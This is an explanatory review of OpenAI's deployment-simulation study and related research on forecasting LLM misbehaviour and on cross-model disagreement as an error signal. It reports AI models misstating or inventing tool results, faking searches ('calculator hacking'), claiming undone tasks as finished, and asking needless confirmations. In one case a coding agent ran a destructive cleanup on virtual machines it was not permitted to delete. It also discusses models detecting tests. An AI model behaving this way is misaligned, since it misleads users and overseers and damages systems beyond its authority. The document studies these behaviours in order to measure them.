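In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations with the company's newer models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with real conversations after release. They call the method *deployment simulation*. The study seems to be the largest published test of replays against later behaviour, although it concerns misbehaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search, and not recommendations.

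### The five steps and the data

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is the *prefix*.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that should resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
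4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the *graders*, language models that decide whether a reply shows a given misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model. The researchers then look at whether their list missed anything important, whether the predicted rises and falls came true, and how close the predicted rates were.

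The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on the models, which would include a bank's agent.

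The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts.

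### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI builds from prompts that made earlier models misbehave, on the nine harmful-content categories that the test covers. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay was right in 84% of the cases with a change this large.

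The comparison slightly favors replay. Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, where no model failed the Challenging Prompts test, so that test predicted no change and was counted as wrong each time. Without those cases, replay was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

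Replay can also forecast the rates themselves. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
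| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate tripled, and the replay forecast the new rate almost exactly. In the last row, *calculator hacking* means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

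There is a cheaper forecast that needs no replay, namely that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had predicted that replay would beat it, and for GPT-5.4 it did not. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. For a forecast *p* and a real rate *θ*, the score is

−[*θ* log *p* + (1 − *θ*) log(1 − *p*)],

and lower is better. It measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true, so a large miss in a common category costs the most. Replay lost most on the made-up facts, but gained nearly as much on the misstated tool results. Calculator hacking alone equals almost 90% of the net loss.

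Replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This difference is partly unavoidable, because a no-change forecast is very accurate when rates change little.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. The research paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they seem. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates common categories from rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.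 The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

The evidence that replay beats Challenging Prompts is also weaker for rates than for directions. In the appendix to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay's March forecasts did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin, but its April forecasts did (*p* = 0.006). The researchers then found two mistakes in the figures for the comparison forecasts. Correcting them made replay look worse, and the final result is *p* = 0.047. Because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they ask readers not to treat this result as confirmation.

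Replay can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. This is the only example, and the researchers already knew about the hacking when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

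### Why the replay itself caused the largest errors

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers separated these causes by also replaying the model's own conversations through it.

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | Error it measures |
|---|---|
| Replay on GPT-5.4's conversations against the real rate | replay environment |
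| Replay on GPT-5.2's conversations against replay on GPT-5.4's conversations | older conversations |
| Replay on GPT-5.2's conversations against the real rate | total |

The errors multiply, so two large errors in opposite directions can still produce a fairly good forecast. For example, if the replay environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the real rate.

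Most of the worst forecasts were wrong mainly because of the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the older conversations can account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment for at least a factor of 8.

The researchers suspect the main fault was that they ran the model with different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. They don't trace the exact cause for calculator hacking. This behaviour depends on the browser tool, so small differences in how the environment offers the tool or answers its calls could plausibly change it.

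It is somewhat surprising that the older conversations did so little harm, because they also contain another model's replies. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so the older conversations may matter more if the bank moves to another company's model.

The bank can run the same check by replaying alerts that the source model has already decided. Suppose the source model escalated 24% of 5,000 alerts in August but escalates only 18% of them in the replay. With that many alerts, chance can't explain the gap, so either the replay differs from the real system or the provider has changed the model. If the new model escalates 15% in the replay, it is fairer to compare that with the source model's 18% in the replay than with its 24% in August, which would suggest a large drop.

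OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both cancel out. The errors cancel only if flaws in the replay environment affect both models in the same way, which is doubtful when one model uses tools more than the other.

The age of the conversations still matters. For a typical category, weekly rates varied more while a single model was in service than they did between one model and the next. This variation came partly from changes to the system prompt, not only from changes in what users asked. The researchers drew conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

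### Can a language model stand in for the tools?

The forecasts so far concern chat, but OpenAI also wanted to know how a new model would behave as a coding agent inside the company. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an untested model make those calls on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

The researchers therefore used a tool simulator. They took about 120,000 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 in Codex by OpenAI's own employees and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn, with GPT-5.4 playing the tools. To make its answers more realistic, they gave the simulator:

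- the original run, so that an identical call could get the identical result, including any error or lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

Another GPT-5.4 then received the beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one from the replay, and had to pick the real one. It chose the replay 11.6% of the time without the additions and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the 50% expected from guessing. Each addition helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

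The 49.5% measures whether the replay looks real to one judge, not whether the simulated tools returned the results the real ones would have. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. According to OpenAI, the resulting rates of misbehaviour agreed with the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

The simulator also had unusually good material, because OpenAI could restore its code to the exact state it was in for every old run. Few organisations can do this with their systems. The bank could restore the policy documents of 3 August if it had kept every version, but it probably couldn't restore its sanctions provider's database as it was that day.

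### Do models treat a replay as a test?

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The researchers looked for signs of this suspicion in GPT-5.2 during real conversations, replays of its own conversations, and six groups of conventional tests, including mathematics problems and coding tasks. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 judged whether each record came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, or about how its work would be graded or overseen.

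| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It classified 5% of real conversations as tests, partly because some users do test ChatGPT or bring it their homework.

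This is probably the method's clearest success, and a good reason to use the bank's own alerts instead of invented ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how a model reacts to another model's history.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers tested what an auditor could do without them by repeating the study with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. Most of its conversations are short, and all date from 2023 and 2024.

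GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new last reply for 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but would still mislead an auditor in more than a third of cases.

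*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests such predictions on five OpenAI models. Replayed WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, even though GPT-5.1 had no part in the original conversations. However, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a very wide range. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others.

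Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error across categories of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for hiding uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's test of high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They got nearly the same order with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this is weak evidence against such bias.

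The bank should therefore use its own alerts for replays if it can. A public set of compliance cases might help it choose which models to try first, but older and simpler cases would predict a model's behavior least well where the bank's agent relies most on tools.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. OpenAI's researchers tested the company's own method on its own models, using private data that nobody else can examine. They published failures as well as successes, including mistakes in their own analysis. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat replays, but to check the forecasts they need the rates OpenAI observed in actual use.

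OpenAI has kept using the method but has had few chances to verify it. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the company published forecasts for ChatGPT and warned that they probably had a meaningful bias. By the next system card, it had changed the replay software so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates.

The GPT-5.6 system card gives some indirect evidence instead. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For coding agents, the replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users would object to. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others.

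The tool simulator did less well this time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the replay passed for the real run in 42% of comparisons, possibly because a more capable judge is better at telling the two apart.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is another forecast, and it needs the same check against real use.

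### From misbehaviour rates to the bank's alerts

The bank could copy the procedure fairly closely. Before switching, it would replay a few thousand recent alerts with both models, write down the escalation rate it expects from the new one, and fix the rules for labelling the answers. After a month, it would compare the forecast with the real rate. It should also write down the no-change forecast before switching, because if that is closer to the real rate, the replays did not improve the estimate.

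Escalations are far more common than the misbehaviours in OpenAI's study, so the bank needs to replay far fewer cases, but it can tolerate much less error. Being wrong by a factor of 1.5 hardly matters if it means 15 harassing replies in 100,000 instead of 10. If the bank expects its new model to escalate 3,000 of 10,000 alerts a month, the same error could mean 4,500 escalations, and the bank would need 50% more investigators.

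Replays can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. With 200 replayed alerts, the bank has a 95% chance of seeing a particular failure at least once only if it occurs in about 1.5% of alerts or more. A model that mishandles an unusual type of sanctions match, and so fails on one alert in a thousand, would probably pass, so the bank also needs to replay cases chosen for their difficulty.

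OpenAI's replays also cover just one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Simulating several steps may matter more for an agent, because it chooses its own next step, whereas a user usually asks the next question regardless of the model's reply.

The study also forecasts rates, not individual answers. The conversations after a release are new, so the researchers could compare only averages. If the bank's new model escalates 30% of alerts both in the replay and in use, the forecast was accurate, but the auditor still doesn't know what the model would have recommended for the importer.

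A forecast can look accurate even when the graders make mistakes, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds ten flags per 100,000 to both figures, which is as many as the whole rate in some categories. The bank's labels are simpler, since a program can count escalations with few mistakes. But the count doesn't distinguish justified escalations from unnecessary ones, so the new model could match its forecast of 30% exactly while escalating the wrong alerts.

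## Does disagreement between models reveal a bad recommendation?

The bank can check whether its new model escalates the right alerts only if it knows the right answer for each one, which it seldom does. It can more easily use replays to list the alerts that two models decide differently. How useful this list is depends on how often a disputed recommendation is wrong, and on whether an alert like the importer's has only one right answer.

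### What follows from disagreement alone

Suppose first that every alert has exactly one right answer. When one model recommends "escalate" and another "dismiss", at least one of them is wrong, so each disagreement adds at least one error to the models' combined total. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *d* is the share of alerts on which they disagree, then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*.

If the two models disagree on 30% of alerts, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so they average at least 15%. The bank can work this out without knowing the correct answer for any alert.

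The true average may be much higher. With only two possible answers, a disagreement contains exactly one error, while an agreement contains either none or two. Therefore

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*s*,

where *s* is the share of alerts on which both models are wrong. Comparing the models reveals *d* but not *s*.

The bound also doesn't show which model is wrong. The models could disagree on 30% of alerts because one makes no mistakes and the other gets 30% wrong, or because each gets a different 15% wrong.

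The same holds for repeated runs on one alert. In the earlier example, model A escalated the importer's alert in 80% of runs and model B in 60%, so if we pair one run from each model, the two disagree in 44% of pairs. Their average error rate must be at least half that, or 22%. If "escalate" is right, the models are wrong in 20% and 40% of runs, an average of 30%. If "dismiss" is right, they are wrong in 80% and 60%, an average of 70%. Both averages are above 22%, so the auditor can't use this bound to tell which answer is right.

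Adding more models doesn't always resolve a disagreement. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four language models judged whether agents had succeeded in conversations with customers, and they split two to two on 27% of the conversations. Two judges must be wrong in every tie, so the judges' average error rate was at least 13.5%. The rule for ties also affected the comparison between the two agents tested. In the retail tasks, counting ties as failures put the gap between the agents' success rates off by 0.5 percentage points, while counting them as successes overstated it by 8.3 points.

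The bank also can't just tell each model that the other disagrees and ask it to think again. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered a yes-or-no question from the evidence it had. A second assistant, introduced as a specialist, then gave the opposite answer without explaining why, and the first model answered again. The disagreement lowered the accuracy of every model tested except Claude Opus 4.8.

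A model with 90% accuracy has nine right answers for each wrong one. If it is nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, its gains and losses cancel out. If the ratio is lower, its accuracy falls. All the models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but only Opus 4.8 had a high enough ratio to improve its accuracy.

All of this assumes exactly one right answer, but the bank might accept either recommendation for the importer's file. The models can then disagree in 44% of pairs without making an error. The bank may still dislike this disagreement, because whether a customer waits nine days for a payment would depend on which model handles the alert.

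### How often is a disputed recommendation wrong?

Very few studies have tested whether disagreement between models reveals an agent's bad recommendations, because someone has to judge the right answer in each case. The most relevant is *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026), which covers an agent that home-care agencies use to fill open shifts. The agent decides whether the agency should contact each caregiver about the shift.

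The agent ran on GPT-5.4-nano. Wang trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 11,621 of the agent's recorded decisions and then gave it the prompts from 880 others. In the terms used here, this is a frozen replay on a different model. The smaller model disagreed with the recorded decision in 77 cases, about 9%.

A professional scheduler then judged the 77 disputed cases without knowing which model had made which decision. The scheduler sided with the smaller model 48 times and with the recorded decision 29 times. The scheduler also judged a sample of 115 cases in which the models agreed. Using these judgments, Wang estimated that, over all 880 cases, the recorded decisions were 86.6% accurate and the smaller model's were 88.8% accurate.

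The two error rates, 13.4% and 11.2%, add up to 24.6%, far above the minimum of about 9%. By the equation above, both models were wrong in about 8% of all cases, or roughly 70, and disagreement did not reveal these errors.

| | Cases | Recorded decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 77 | 48 (62%) |
| Models agree | 803 | about 70 (9%) |

A recorded decision was about seven times as likely to be wrong when the other model disagreed with it as when it agreed. Reviewing only the disputed 9% of cases would have found about 41% of the wrong decisions. But most of the errors were in cases where the models agreed, so comparing the two could not have found them.

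Disagreement can therefore help reviewers decide what to check first. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) recommends using it this way. Two models label the same web pages, and the pages they label differently go into a queue for specialists, who check them against official sources.

Overall accuracy can also hide which errors a model makes. The smaller model rejected 2% of the caregivers the scheduler would have contacted, compared with 10% for the recorded decisions. But it approved 27% of those the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20%. Similarly, a bank's new model could be right in most disagreements and still dismiss more alerts that deserve an investigation.

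One scheduler judged all the cases, and another might have decided some differently. The 95% confidence interval for the share of disputes decided in the smaller model's favor is 51% to 72%, so its lead over the recorded decisions is fairly uncertain. The smaller model was also trained on GPT-5.4-nano's decisions, so it probably shares more of that model's mistakes than an unrelated model would.

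The 9% disagreement between the two models' recorded decisions is also oddly low. When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on 150 of the prompts, it repeated its recorded decision only 72.7% of the time, a self-disagreement of about 27%. The smaller model ran at temperature zero, so its self-disagreement should be close to zero, and the average of the two is about 14%. The formula for excess disagreement shows that cross-model disagreement can't be lower than this average.

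The recorded decisions and the later runs must therefore differ. One likely reason is that Wang had removed recorded rejections that lacked a proper justification, so the recorded set may be cleaner than the agent's everyday work. A bank that replays all its alerts could find more disagreement and a different share of errors.

### Can a second model detect a confident mistake?

If the source model escalates an alert in all twenty replays, its self-disagreement is zero, but it may have been wrong every time. More replays of the same model won't reveal this kind of error. A second model might, if it doesn't make the same mistake.

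Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure disagreement without asking the second model for an answer. The first model answers a question. The second model then reads the question and the answer, and the software records the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. *Cross-model perplexity* is

exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ₜ],

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ₜ is the second model's probability for token *t*, given the question and the earlier tokens. If the answer is the single token "escalate" and the second model gives it a probability of 0.6, the perplexity is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. At a probability of 0.02 it is 50. For longer answers, the formula takes a kind of average over the tokens. A high value means that the second model finds the answer surprising, which may be a sign that it is wrong.

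A common way to score such a signal is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether two models disagree, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers that the signal flags and the share of right answers that it does not flag. In the home-care test, these shares were about 41% and 96%, so disagreement had an AUROC of about 0.68 for the recorded decisions.

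On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models. The first model's own uncertainty, measured from how widely it spread its probabilities over possible tokens, scored 0.595. On TriviaQA, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal, beating cross-model perplexity in nine of 14 pairs when the models also received a text containing the answer.

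The worst TriviaQA result came when Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, meaning wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than right ones, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a second model is of little use if it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. It can also assign high perplexity to a correct answer because the wording is unfamiliar.

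They also tried a simpler method, in which the second model answers the question itself and they check whether the two answers match. This is essentially what a replay does. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first.

| Test | First model's own uncertainty | Cross-model perplexity | Comparing the two answers |
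|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with a text | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without a text | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.898 |

Comparing answers did best on all four tests. It takes more computing, but that matters little to an auditor with a few hundred alerts. It also works without token probabilities, which many providers of hosted models don't disclose for text the customer supplies.

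These results probably overstate how well disagreement works as a warning sign, because the second model was always the better one. In one of the mathematics pairs, the first model solved 37% of the problems and the second solved 90%. Comparing their answers had an AUROC of 0.985, but the second model's answers were close to an answer key. If the bank knew that one of its models was so much better at judging alerts, it would just use that model.

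Gorbett and Jana didn't test a second model that was weaker than the first. In the two MMLU pairs with almost equal accuracy, cross-model perplexity did no better than the first model's own uncertainty. The models were also small, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The questions had short answers that someone could look up or calculate, unlike a recommendation about the importer's file.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the text that models write, so it also works with hosted models. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation and summarising. The usual method takes ten answers from one model and measures how much they differ in meaning. Their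 method also uses ten answers, but takes two from each of the five models and measures how much the answers of the model under test differ from those of the others.

They also subtract the variation within the model under test from the difference between models, whereas excess disagreement subtracts the average variation of both models. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, their measure was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A second model can therefore help identify wrong answers even when repeated runs of the model under test all agree.

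In every task, comparing models gave a higher AUROC than repeating one model, averaged over the five models. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. In a separate test on difficult factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The practical benefit was smaller than readers might expect from these figures. When the system withheld the 20% of HotpotQA answers that looked least certain, 69.2% of the remaining answers were correct with the new method and 66.2% with the old one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the new method lowered the figure from 75.0% to 73.0%. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes may explain some of these differences.

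The difference between models was least informative where many answers were acceptable. Two good summaries of an article can have little in common, so models may differ a lot without any of them being wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found the difference most useful where the models usually gave the same right answer but made different mistakes. The bank's agent has only two labels, so its answers can't differ in wording, but both labels could still be defensible.

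A second model also has to reveal something beyond the repeated runs of the source model that the auditor already needs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models as agents on 200 HotpotQA questions, ten times each. The variation in an agent's actions predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points to 87–88%, but only 54% to 62% of the questions were answered. The bank should therefore check how often the source model's runs disagree before it pays for another model. If the source model dismisses the importer's alert in four of twenty runs, the auditor already has a reason to review it.

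### Do disagreements point to unclear instructions?

Two models might be given the same facts from the importer's file and still disagree about whether six quiet years count as "reasonable grounds", in which case the fault would lie with the bank's policy.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such faults in *model specifications*, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. They generated over 300,000 user requests that force a choice between two values, such as whether an internet company should charge poorer regions less. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. In more than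 70,000 cases, most of the models differed substantially.

The researchers then checked whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one that was public. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and could flag an answer as a violation or as ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of five models flagged | All five flagged |
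|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The paper reports that all five models violate the specification 5 to 13 times as often when disagreement is high. The two ends of that range have different baselines. The lower figure compares the last row with the first (5.1% against 1.1%, a factor of 4.6). The higher one compares the requests with the most and the least disagreement within a set chosen for disagreement among the OpenAI models (9.7% against 0.7%). The exact factor is uncertain because both figures count ambiguous answers as violations and the 1.1% represents only about eleven requests.

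It is useful to look for cases in which all the models fail, because if five models try very different answers and none complies, the rules may not allow a compliant answer. For example, OpenAI's specification told models to assume good intentions but also restricted dangerous information. If a request could come from a genuine researcher or from someone planning harm, both helping and refusing can break a rule. In other cases a rule was vague, such as the instruction to take an "objective point of view".

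The middle column is closer to what an auditor sees. When the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges usually flagged at least one answer, but in 18% of those cases every answer passed. In one example, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The answers differed a lot in helpfulness, but none broke a rule, so the error bound doesn't apply to cases like this.

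The judges themselves often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. The three judges' agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues see this as further evidence that the rules are unclear, which is plausible, but the disagreement also makes the violation rates less reliable. In a post about the study on Anthropic's alignment blog, they add that training data and training methods make models differ, so unclear specifications may not be the only cause of disagreement between models.

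Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, is more sceptical that disagreement merely reflects unclear rules. He collected 832 separate conditions from laws, financial guidance, an agent's rules, synthetic examples and two benchmarks, then asked four models whether a fixed check could settle each one. For example, a program can check whether a company has kept its logs for twenty-four months, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure is "adequate".

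The models' answers matched almost perfectly on clear cases but often conflicted on real regulations. At least one model differed from the others on 65% of the conditions from the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o classified 41 of 231 regulatory conditions as checkable by a program, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. On 73 rules for a company's credit agent, GPT-4o classified more as checkable than Llama did, 62 compared with 48. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that a model that is cautious about sanctions will also be cautious about, say, unusual cash deposits.

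Rhodes argues that the models aren't showing reasonable doubt about difficult rules, because they gave firm and opposite answers. His instructions forbade hedging, so the models could only give firm answers, which weakens this argument. He has better evidence from rewording the rules without changing their meaning. Under one set of rewordings, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of the disputed conditions but on only 7% of the clear ones. This doesn't prove that the models were making errors, because small changes in wording can also change the answer when a decision is close.

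The most useful result for the bank is that clearer instructions made the models agree more often without reliably making them correct. When Rhodes added a step-by-step procedure and worked examples, the share of disputed AI Act conditions fell from 65% to 34%. Across all the regulations, 71 conditions went from disputed to unanimous, but the unanimous answer was correct for only 57.7% of them. Always answering that a program could check the condition would have been correct for 74.6%. With a different set of equally correct examples, accuracy on the conditions that became unanimous was 75.9%.

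If the bank adds examples of "reasonable grounds" to its policy, its models will probably agree more often, but not necessarily on what the compliance department intended. To check this, the bank would have to compare the models' answers with its own officers' answers, preferably on alerts that don't resemble the examples.

Another language model supplied the correct answers for the regulations, so Rhodes repeated the test with 53 financial rules that a person had sorted. The models still disagreed on 34% of them, but this time they all leaned towards saying that a rule needs judgement. This suggests that opposite biases are common in some collections of rules but not in all. On the credit agent's rules, the models often made the same mistake, which disagreement can't reveal.

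### What a disagreement can mean

For the importer's alert, at least four explanations are possible.

| Possible meaning | What might have happened | Is one recommendation wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One model overlooked the partial match or misread the policy | Probably |
| Missing evidence | The director's date of birth is missing, and the models made different assumptions | Not necessarily, given what the file contained |
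| Unclear instructions | The models interpreted "reasonable grounds" differently | Only if the bank decides what the words should mean |
| Different priorities | One model gave more weight to the risk of missing a sanctioned person, the other to the harm of delaying a legitimate payment | Only if the bank has said which matters more |

These explanations can also occur together. The missing date of birth matters more because the policy has no rule for incomplete information, so the models' priorities can influence their recommendations. A split between "escalate" and "dismiss" looks the same whichever explanation applies, so the auditor needs further tests to tell them apart.

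People can disagree for the same reasons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders who labelled texts in 14 studies, and finds that the models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided the humans. If the bank's officers disagree about the same alerts as its models, the alerts or the policy is probably ambiguous, though people can also disagree because a case is difficult and some of them get it wrong.

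In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families received the same incomplete information about patients and could make a decision, ask for more information or defer. Pairs of models chose differently in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases. If only one choice were right in each case, the two models that disagreed most would have an average error rate of at least about 31%. But asking and deferring may both be sensible when information is missing, so this minimum may not apply.

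The three models also differed significantly in how often they chose each option overall, so at least part of the disagreement came from general tendencies, not just different reactions to particular patients. Such a tendency may come from a model's priorities or from a systematic mistake. If the bank's new model escalates fewer alerts of every kind, someone at the bank has to decide how many unnecessary investigations to accept to avoid missing one sanctioned payee.

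## What does agreement between models prove?

In the home-care test, most of the wrong decisions were in cases where the two models agreed. So if the source model and a new model both escalate the importer's alert, the bank's trust in the recommendation should depend on how often such models are wrong on the same cases.

### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose two models each judge 90% of the bank's alerts correctly, and every alert has one right answer. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of alerts and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82% of alerts, and about 1.2% of those answers (1/82) are wrong.

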